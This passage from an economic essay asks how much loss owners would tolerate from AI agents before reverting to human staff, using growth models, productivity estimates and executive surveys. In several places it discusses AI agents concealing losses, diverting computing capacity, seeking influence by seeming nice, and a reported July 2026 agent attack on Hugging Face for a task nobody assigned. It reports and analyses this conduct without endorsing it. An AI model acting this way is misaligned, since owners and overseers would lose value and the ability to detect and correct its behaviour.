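Such rivals may be easier to find than equally good human managers. Carlier and Davidson expected competition to be stronger among AI agents because copying an AI is easier than teaching a person. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that people can copy AI capabilities for the cost of the computing power, which eliminates the extra pay that scarce human skills command. But copies of a model also have the same strengths and weaknesses, so a copy from another supplier puts pressure on the price while misbehaving in the same ways as the original.

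A rival limits how much more the current system can lose than the rival does. In the table, that difference is always $1 million, the current system's advantage in faithful value. If both systems have the same flaw and their losses rise together, the owner has no reason to switch between them, and only the option of using human staff limits the losses. Pinter leaves to future research how far switching between AI providers would discipline them, and how much shared weaknesses or collusion would undermine that discipline. In Christiano's scenario, many systems fail together, so people could not turn to a rival.

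The owner also has to recognise which system behaves better. If a rival system loses $5 million but conceals $4.5 million of the loss, the owner will mistake it for the well-behaved system in the table. Christiano warned that giving more influence to AI systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for an influence-seeker.

An older version of the same AI can also serve as a rival. The owner whose upgrade reduced income from $8 million to $7 million would do better to return to the old version, if the supplier still offered it and the owner could tell that the new one was worse.

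### Would people stop using AI they could not control?

Carlier and Davidson replied to Armstrong that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would promptly realise this and stop using the systems. They concluded that if people are using AI, we should expect the contracts to be enforceable. A commenter on the post objected that people might know they couldn't enforce the contracts and keep using AI anyway, because the benefits outweighed the losses.

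The staying condition supports the commenter. Suppose AI agents would take 10% of the faithful value under an enforceable contract and 60% without one. If AI is worth twice as much as human staff, the ceiling on losses is 50%, so owners who lose 60% will leave. If it is worth ten times as much, the ceiling is 90%, and owners who lose 60% will stay because they still get four times what human staff would earn for them. Carlier and Davidson's inference therefore works best when AI is only modestly better than people, and weakens as AI's advantage grows.

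Firms in Pinter's model use AI agents even though they cannot enforce how the agents use computing capacity. This is partly because the model assumes that firms cannot produce anything without AI. The losses may also be small. Pinter asked several AI models to estimate the parameter values, and their central answers imply that agents divert about 1% to 7% of capacity. If an owner whose agents diverted 7% of capacity also lost 7% of the value that faithful agents would provide, AI would need to be only about 8% better than the fallback to be worth keeping. However, AI models' guesses about AI misbehaviour are weak evidence, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

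In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pinter cites the attack as an example of AI agents harming other firms. Customers kept using OpenAI's models. This is some evidence that customers don't quickly leave when agents cause harm, but it isn't a close test, because the attack did little to reduce the value those customers got for their money.

People would also have to notice the problem in time and still be able to leave. An influence-seeking system would try not to give its users a reason to leave until they had no alternative. Carlier and Davidson themselves allowed that a principal might knowingly use an AI that could do something catastrophic, for instance during a war, because the principal expects to gain even though humanity as a whole can expect to lose.

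## 2017 to 2026: models in which the gap becomes very large

The examples so far have assumed that AI agents could be worth two, ten or a hundred times as much to an owner as human staff. Some models of economic growth produce ratios like these. They treat production as many tasks, such as packing parcels and answering complaints, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Dividing the output of an economy that uses AI by its output without AI gives a rough value for k, and 1 − 1/k is the tolerance ceiling as a share of the faithful value. This method tends to overestimate both, because V is what remains after paying for the AI, while output includes the cost of the machines.

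### Why the last tasks matter most

Later papers build on a 2017 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* treats AI as the latest step in two centuries of automation. They assumed that tasks are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even when machines do some tasks perfectly and in unlimited amounts.

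The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5. Write yᵢ for the amount of task i that gets done and Y for output. Then

1/Y = the average of 1/yᵢ over all tasks.

Before AI, every yᵢ is 1, and so is Y. If machines then do half the tasks in unlimited amounts, half the terms fall to zero, the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If they do 90% of the tasks, output rises tenfold. The same thing happens to an order that passes through ten one-hour steps: making nine of them instantaneous cuts the wait from ten hours to one. In general, if machines do a share s of the tasks,

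k = 1/(1 − s), and therefore 1 − 1/k = s.

In this case, the tolerance ceiling as a share of the faithful value equals the share of tasks that AI has taken over. For other elasticities, k is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

This calculation keeps human effort on each remaining task fixed. If half the tasks are automated and people move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice the effort and output quadruples. With 90% automation, output rises a hundredfold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the version in which people move.

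| Share of tasks automated | k if effort per task is fixed (σ = 0.5) | k if people move to the remaining tasks (σ = 0.5) | k if effort per task is fixed (σ = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 |

The gap grows very large only when AI takes over the last few tasks. In the first column, a mail-order firm that earns $1 million a year with human staff gains another $1 million a year when AI takes over the first half of its tasks, and $50 million a year when AI's share of tasks rises from 98% to 99%.

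Automation can also approach 100% without explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy can grow at a steady rate forever. In their example, people do fewer and fewer of the tasks, but labour still ends up with about two thirds of income because automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the rest. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy.

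With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of about 2% a year, roughly the usual rate in rich countries. After 50 years, output would be 2.7 times that of an economy that had stopped automating at the start, so the ceiling would be 63%. Even ordinary progress, if it lasts long enough, therefore makes the old way of working a poor fallback.

### Weak links and the replies

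In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They apply the same formula but measure s as a share of costs, which is easier to observe than a share of tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so perfect, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. They also consider a more speculative case in which AI does half of all paid work, worth a third of output, with infinite productivity. At their preferred σ of 0.3, output then rises by less than a fifth and the tolerance ceiling is 16%.

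The ceiling depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the same change would raise output by half and the ceiling would be 33%. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple and the ceiling would be 70%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. The elasticity between tasks may well be lower, because when firms can hand tasks over to machines, capital can replace labour more easily than one task can replace another.

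Jones and Tonetti chose other parameters to fit American history. They estimate that since 1950, machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation had spread, which they admit was a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT overstated the pace by a factor of two, their estimate falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

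If AI continues the historical pattern, they project growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 would be 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, which would put the ceiling on agency loss at about 12%. But the constant-growth path already includes much automation. They estimate that private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. A principal whose only alternative was to stop automating would therefore accept a loss much larger than 12%.

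In their faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model has no upper limit on income once the last weak link is gone, though infinite income isn't a serious prediction.

Coey (2026) replied in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas in practice firms have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no AI that speeds up AI research and no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them. The objections are good, particularly the one about bottlenecks, since progress on those tasks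 is the most profitable. Some of those tasks may still be hard to improve. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper it discusses. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, so the difference is partly about how quickly s will rise, which the bottleneck formula cannot determine.

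Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, because damage to a single link can cause large losses. The formula shows this for an AI agent given one of ten equally important tasks, with σ at 0.5. If the agent does the task perfectly and without limit, output rises by 11%. If the agent lets it fall to a tenth of its former level, output falls by 47%. The agency loss would then be more than five times the tolerance ceiling.

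### Models of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak. They give three arguments that AI could cause it. One is that automating 90% of tasks would raise output a hundredfold, which would be explosive growth if it happened within about a decade. They consider this the weakest of the three, partly because it assumes unlimited machine effort. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

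The other two depend on AI that can substitute for people across the board. Firms can invest in more machines but have never been able to manufacture workers. If AI makes that possible, extra output pays for extra AI workers, who produce more output. When some of these workers do research, growth accelerates, provided that a 1% increase in capital, including AI workers, raises output by at least 0.68%. Even without new ideas, growth could exceed 30% a year if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that one would cost about $15,000, based on a guess at how much computing the human brain does. They calculate that saving a fifth of income would then be enough for such growth. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they guessed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, but hardware prices had been halving about every two and a half years.

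They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because governments would gain so much from AI. If output grew by 30% a year for ten years, while an economy without AI grew by 3% a year, k would be about 10 and the ceiling 90%.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do more complex tasks. If there is always a long tail of harder tasks, growth can continue at the familiar 2% a year. But the human brain is finite, so human tasks may have a maximum complexity. In the paper's main scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, machines reach that maximum within 20 years. The economy can then build every input it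 needs, and output grows by 18% a year in the long run.

Twenty years of growth at 18% instead of 2% would give a k of about 18 and a ceiling of 95%. People would not consume all of the extra output, though, because Korinek and Suh's formula and parameter values imply that the economy reinvests 56% of its output in the long run. Growth would also fade if production needed a resource in fixed supply, such as land or certain minerals. The economy eventually stagnates even in a version of the model where such a resource earns only 10% of income.

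### Growth that follows computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches an unlimited gap by a slower route. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. He assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The economy then automates all bottleneck work eventually, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. If all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

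Y = A × (Q + C),

where Q is the economy's computing power, C is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Since C stays fixed while Q grows, output eventually rises in proportion to computing power and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Using AI for research makes growth faster, but output does not become infinite in finite time.

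Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and as many as 10^54 for all computers in the distant future. Eight billion brains at the higher figure would perform less than 10^28 operations per second. Computers would perform about 10^26 times as many, which would put the ceiling at practically 100%.

Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer than before automation, because they could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce what they used to. In the terms used here, the fallback H stays at its old level while V grows without limit. But Restrepo notes that this works only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone that needed land or energy would have to compete for them with a much richer AI economy. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of such resources, which would limit the harm.

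Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers are safe. It is unclear whether moving from today's partly automated economy to full automation would benefit them. They also question whether computing power will keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although the chips that AI runs on have held up better. AI may also cost too much to use even for tasks it can do. They cite a study of computer vision estimating that people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks AI could already do, even if AI's costs halved every year.

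The table below converts the different scenarios into tolerance ceilings. The fallback varies from row to row, which accounts for some of the spread.

| Scenario | Fallback | k | Ceiling as a share of V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect software, σ = 0.5 (Jones and Tonetti) | Economy as it is | 1.02 | 2% |
| Historical pattern continues until 2060 (Jones and Tonetti) | Constant growth | 1.13 | 12% |
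| AI does a third of the economy's work perfectly, σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Economy as it is | 1.19 | 16% |
| 1% of remaining tasks automated each year for 50 years (Aghion and colleagues) | No further automation | 2.7 | 63% |
| 30% growth for ten years (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 3% growth | 10 | 90% |
| 18% growth for 20 years (Korinek and Suh) | 2% growth | 18 | 95% |
| Unlimited computing power (Restrepo) | No-AGI zone | No limit | Approaches 100% |

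These ratios apply to whole economies, and a single firm may be in a very different position. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, a worker and a unit of capital do every task equally well and cost the same to hire. One owner could replace all the machines with people and lose nothing, so that owner's tolerance ceiling is zero. If every owner tried this, there would be far too few people and output would collapse. The ratios therefore matter much more to a state deciding whether to give up AI altogether than to an owner who can hire people at the going wage. In Restrepo's model, people are as cheap as AI only in the work where they save the most computing power, so hiring them to do arithmetic by hand would still cost far more than using AI.

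### Human checking as a bottleneck

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) think the main limit on AI's value is the cost of checking its work, which most of these models leave out. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and expertise. They expect AI agents to take on more and more work that people cannot afford to verify. In their view, early uses of AI such as chat, images and short pieces of code caught on because a person can check the output in seconds.

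If checking is 5% of the work and only people can do it, the bottleneck formula gives k = 20, however good the AI is at everything else. With σ at 0.3, k would be only 3.6. Human checking would then keep the tolerance ceiling well below 100% except in the very long run.

But an owner can skip the checks, unlike most bottlenecks. A mail-order firm has to pack its goods to sell them, but it doesn't have to audit its agents. Suppose human staff would earn the owner $1 million. AI agents under close human supervision would lose nothing and earn $10 million, and unsupervised agents would earn $100 million if they were faithful. The supervised agents are now the owner's best alternative, so the ceiling on the unsupervised agents' loss is $90 million. An owner who expected them to lose $50 million would expect to earn more by dropping the checks. But without checks it is hard to tell a loss of $50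 million from one of $95 million, and the larger loss would leave the owner with $5 million, half of what the supervised agents would have earned.

Catalini and colleagues similarly conclude that deploying unverified AI becomes rational for individual firms, while hidden problems build up across the economy. So human checking strictly limits only the value that principals can *confirm*. Dropping the checks raises both the faithful value and the loss that could go unnoticed.

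Much depends on whether AI can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check and so create false confidence. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because AI is taking over the routine work that turns people into experts, and that would weaken the human fallback too.

### Firms without people

The growth models largely ignore the difficulty of getting many workers to cooperate. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a firm's productivity depends on its workers' skills and on how well they coordinate. In its main example, a coder scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's weaker skill holds it back, so each would score 1.8 alone, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers would score 5. A human team can therefore beat an AI system that is better than any of its members, so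 comparing AI with individual workers makes the fallback look worse than it is.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. With the example's figures for coders and writers, output per worker peaks at six people. Beyond that, meetings and misunderstandings lose more output than an extra colleague adds. AI agents might escape this limit because copies of the same model can share all their information about a job. If their coordination score rose above 1, each additional agent would make the others more productive. One giant AI firm could then take over any market large enough to absorb its output.

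In one version of the example, AI agents score 4 in both skills and cost the same as people. When their coordination score reaches about 0.85, firms made up entirely of AI agents become slightly cheaper than human-only firms, which disappear at once. Employment among coders and writers falls from twelve to zero. At that point k, measured as output per dollar, is barely above 1. The example's formula puts k at only about 1.7 as the coordination score approaches 1, which gives a ceiling of 40%. Beyond that, only the size of the market limits it.

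The example suggests that human-run firms could vanish while AI's advantage was still tiny, although it is not a forecast. In the model, people can form a new firm whenever doing so is profitable, but in reality an owner who became dissatisfied after the gap had widened might find no experienced human teams to hire.

*Organizing Intelligence* argues that AI agents still coordinate poorly. It cites a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks. It also cites Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did organise themselves in large numbers, but for a task nobody had given them.

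### How agents do on whole jobs

In all these models, the share of work that AI can do is an assumption or a projection. One direct measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

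Suppose a firm has AI attempt every project, checks the results and pays a freelancer to redo the failures. With a success rate of 41.3%, if the AI and the checking cost nothing, the firm saves 41.3% of its freelance bill. It gets 1.7 times as much work for its money, and the ceiling is 41.3%. The success rate does not mean that AI is worth 41.3% as much as a freelancer, or that it raises the firm's value by 41.3%. If checking a project costs 20% of a freelancer's fee, the firm gets 1.27 times as much work for its money and the ceiling falls to about 21%. In this simple case, the ceiling is the success rate minus the cost of checking as a share of the freelancer's fee. At the 2.5% success rate of 2025, checking would have wiped out the gain if it cost more than 2.5% of that fee.

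The value ratio could also be much higher than the success rate suggests. An AI system might do a project at a thousandth of the cost, or do one that no freelancer could. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that any success rate above zero would be transformative if the task were to make a scientific breakthrough. The essay argues that a higher test score usually indicates a more capable model but doesn't show how many times more capable it is.

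METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

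That does not make the models 27 times as valuable. Their value to a firm's owner depends on how much of the firm's work they can do, what their failures cost and whether the work they can't do delays the rest. If nearly all of a firm's tasks took less than an hour, a horizon of 27 hours might add little. If the firm could not work faster until the models could do one essential 30-hour task, extending the horizon from 27 hours to 30 could be worth more than all the earlier progress. METR's new tasks also have answers that are easy to check, and Catalini and colleagues would expect AI's value to be easiest to realise in such work.

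## 2024 to 2026: estimates that the gap is modest

The growth models describe what would happen if machines did most or all of the work. Other economists have estimated how much work AI will take over in the next few years and how much money that will save. Some of their estimates put the value ratio, k, barely above 1 for the economy as a whole.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Acemoglu got the 0.66% figure by multiplying a few numbers, most of them from other researchers' work.

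| Step | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Share of US work, weighted by wages, that AI could affect | 20% |
| Share of that work in which AI would pay for itself within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all work affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour costs in that work | 27% |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% |
| Saving on total costs (27% × 53.5%) | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

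The 20% comes from a study that had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 occupational tasks. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if AI, combined with software people might build on it, could affect more than half of the task's activities. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and he admitted that applying it to all AI was a big step.

The 27% is the average of the results from two experiments. In one, office workers with ChatGPT wrote press releases and short reports 40% faster. In the other, a custom AI tool helped customer service staff handle queries about 14% faster. Acemoglu treated these time savings as cost savings.

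He thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because these tasks were easy for AI to learn, with simple rules and a clear measure of success. Diagnosing a patient or advising a client is harder to learn. He estimated that about 27% of the exposed work is harder in this way and guessed that AI would save only 7% of its labour costs, which lowers the gain to 0.53%. If he included a third experiment, in which programmers finished a task 56% faster, the 0.66% estimate would rise to 0.89%.

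Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain changed little between versions, from 0.71% in an April 2024 draft to 0.66% in the published article. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports a gain of 1.1% to 1.6%, but that is his estimate for GDP, which also counts the output from extra investment. Acemoglu points out that people consume less to fund this investment. The productivity figure is therefore the better guide to the value gap.

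### Hulten's theorem

Multiplying a share of the economy by a cost saving is justified by a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If answering customers makes up 5% of the mail-order firm's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the firm's total costs fall by 0.5%. Hulten showed that the same multiplication works for a whole economy, so a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity by the improvement times that activity's share of GDP.

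The changes that follow, as people switch jobs, prices move and firms reorganise, matter only if the improvement is large or the economy was inefficient to begin with. In an efficient economy, the last worker in packing adds about as much value as the last worker in customer service, so moving a few people from one to the other gains almost nothing.

The theorem becomes unreliable for large improvements, but the bottleneck formula from the growth models gives a rough check. If AI did the affected 4.6% of work perfectly, in unlimited amounts and for free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output would rise by about 5%, or by about 10% if the people who used to do that work moved to other tasks. So the gap could be very large only if AI took on more than 4.6% of the work, or if it had effects that Acemoglu leaves out, such as new products and better science.

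### Small for the economy, larger for the user

A productivity gain of 0.66% puts k at 1.0066 and the tolerance ceiling at about 0.7% of output. In an economy producing $30 trillion a year, that is about $200 billion. A government that expected larger losses from AI, and could abolish it at no cost, would do better to abolish it.

The ceiling is higher for someone who uses AI for one of the affected tasks. Suppose a report takes $100 worth of staff time without AI and $73 worth with it. The user could lose up to $27 per report to errors, padding or planted recommendations before the old method became the better choice. As a share of the labour cost, that is about 40 times the ceiling for the economy.

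An owner's profit can be even more sensitive. Suppose the mail-order firm has sales of $10 million and costs of $9 million with human staff, which leaves the owner the usual $1 million. The table applies Acemoglu's 14.4% saving to different shares of those costs and assumes that competitors don't force the firm to lower its prices.

| Share of costs AI affects | Faithful value V | Ceiling in dollars | Ceiling as a share of V |
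| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6% | $1.06 million | $60,000 | 6% |
| 20% | $1.26 million | $260,000 | 21% |
| 50% | $1.65 million | $650,000 | 39% |

The top row has the same mix of work as Acemoglu's economy, but the owner's ceiling, as a share of V, is about nine times as high because the owner compares profits and the firm's profit margin is thin. If the firm earned $3 million with human staff, the ceiling in the bottom row would be 18% instead of 39% for the same savings.

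The saving also varies widely around the average. In the customer service experiment, the gains went mostly to less experienced staff, and the most skilled fifth did not get any faster with AI. An owner who employed only people that skilled would have a ceiling of zero, or less after paying for the AI.

### Danish payrolls

Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for effects that had already happened. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as marketing, IT support and teaching, and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how pay and hours changed for workers more and less affected by AI, partly using differences in employers' chatbot policies.

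The study found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT appeared. *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, another version of the study, reports the same for intensive users, early adopters and workplaces that had invested substantially. Most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots in some form, so low adoption does not explain the result.

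But pay and hours do not measure V or H. If a chatbot doubled a marketing team's output and the employer left hours and salaries unchanged, the payroll records would not change. The time workers save is a closer measure, and Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimate that it averages 3%. For a worker who earns $60,000, that is $1,800 a year, which is roughly the most an employer would be willing to lose to the chatbot's mistakes, before subtracting the chatbot's price. The employer gains that much only if the worker spends the saved time on something equally useful.

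The content of jobs did change, as employers reorganised tasks and added new ones. Some of these changes may bring benefits later, so the early records could understate the eventual gap. The records also end before AI agents were in wide use, so they provide little evidence of how much a firm would lose by giving up the agents of late 2026.

### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and universities asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, report that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives saw no effect from it on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average effect was a gain of 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected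 about 2.3%.

If the executives are right, AI will have raised labour productivity by about 1.7% in six years, more than the 1.16% that Acemoglu's basic calculation gives for GDP over ten years. They had predicted their own firms' sales and employment fairly well in the past, but had less practice at predicting the effects of a new technology.

The survey gives little information about firms where the gap is large. Executives chose from five categories, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. If AI had doubled productivity at one firm in a hundred, that firm would have added one percentage point to the true average but only 0.075 points to the measured one. The survey also leaves out firms that did not exist yet, which might be the ones built around AI from the start.

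Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of American firms used it, while a Census Bureau survey put the figure at 18% in December 2025. Fortune reported a year later that the Census figure had reached a quarter. Part of the difference may come from how the surveys define AI, because Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives includes robotics and older kinds of machine learning.

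*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between use and profit in McKinsey's spring 2026 survey of 1,719 people at companies around the world. In the survey, 80% of respondents who used AI said it had made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Some of the missing gain may be agency loss from human employees, who do not always ask for more work when they finish early.

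A small minority reported much better results. About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Among those whose organisations used AI in service operations, 7% said it had cut costs there by at least 20%, while 25% reported a cut of 10% or less. These figures are estimates by respondents, who probably have little idea what costs would have been without AI.

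A more basic problem with using any of these surveys to estimate the ceiling is that executives see their gains *after* any agency loss. They observe V − L − H, while the ceiling is V − H. The mail-order owner at the start would have reported a gain of $600,000, although the ceiling was $1 million. If the agents had misdirected $900,000 instead of $400,000, the owner would have reported only $100,000, but the ceiling would have been the same. A small reported gain is therefore compatible with a large gap if the losses are also large. Nobody has shown that they are, and limited use and the cost of reorganising are simpler explanations for most firms, but the surveys do not separate these from misdirection.

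### Official productivity figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average annual growth rate for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put that rate at 2.2%. The overall figures therefore show no obvious acceleration from AI.

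US productivity figures are too noisy to reveal an effect as small as the one Acemoglu expects. His 0.66% works out at 0.064 percentage points of growth a year. Annualised productivity growth was 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and 3.6% in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That increase is more than thirty times the yearly effect he expects. Even an effect five times as large as his would be hard to find.

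The figures do count against a very large economy-wide gap so far. If AI had made the United States 10% more productive since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it would have added about 2.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That would mean that without AI, productivity would have stopped growing or even fallen, which is hard to believe.

Economists disagree about how much of the recent productivity growth is due to AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Jason Furman, who chaired the US Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, is more positive. He told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has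 AI really raised productivity?"), that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD calculates that total factor productivity did not drive the growth of 2024 and 2025 and fell in 2026.

Furman attributes the small total to firms being at different stages. Most have not used AI on any scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it, without results so far, so their productivity has fallen. Perhaps a tenth have worked it out and gained a lot. Economists call this dip followed by a rise a J-curve. Firms in the dip have receipts below what the old arrangement would earn, and they carry on because they expect V to rise. An owner in that position can't easily tell a temporary cost of learning from a permanent loss.

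There are also signs of larger gains in some parts of the economy. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software companies, which were among the first to use AI heavily. It also includes companies that sell AI, and their booming sales do not measure what AI is worth to buyers. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though executives have an obvious reason to do so whether or not AI has helped.

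### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change. They distinguish advancing AI methods from building useful products, and both from changing how people and organisations work, which is much slower. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades.

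Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also discuss a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Acemoglu qualifies his own estimate by citing research in which firms take at least 20 years to adapt to digital technology before the large gains arrive. If AI follows that pattern, 0.66% is too high for the first ten years. But much of the gain would then come after that, so his estimate could be right for 2034 and still be a poor guide to k in 2050.

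Slow diffusion holds down V for the economy, because many firms go on working in the old way. It also protects H, because those firms keep employing experienced people whom others could hire. But slow adoption elsewhere does not reduce V for a firm that has already reorganised around AI. The speed of diffusion mostly determines how many principals face a large gap, and has much less effect on the size of each one's gap.

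Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that businesses will not find it worthwhile to use AI they control badly, because it will make too many errors. Carlier and Davidson make a similar argument about unenforceable contracts. Both arguments are sound for most firms at the gains the surveys report, but they weaken as k rises.

Forecasters mostly expect moderate effects as well. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of very accurate predictions. The median forecast in each group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private firms. If the whole difference came from AI and lasted ten years, the ceiling would be about 5%.

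In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only about 3.5% a year by 2050. Twenty years of growth at that rate instead of the official long-run 1.7% would give a k of 1.4 and a ceiling of 30%, compared with the 95% implied by Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario over the same length of time.

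A forecaster can expect both very capable AI and a modest gap. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they expect different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they expect different rates of technical progress. Economists who forecast little change cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks, policy responses and the history of earlier technologies. Those are reasonable grounds for caution, but history has no example of a machine that could do most human jobs. The economists disagreed much more about what would happen if such machines existed than about what they actually expected to happen.

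### Estimates built on early models

Acemoglu's two main experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, and later models are far more capable. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates his calculation using experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It projects an average productivity effect of 175.1% from the trend across models, instead of his 27%. Multiplying this by a task share of 19.9% and a labour share of 57% gives an economy-wide gain of about 20%, thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

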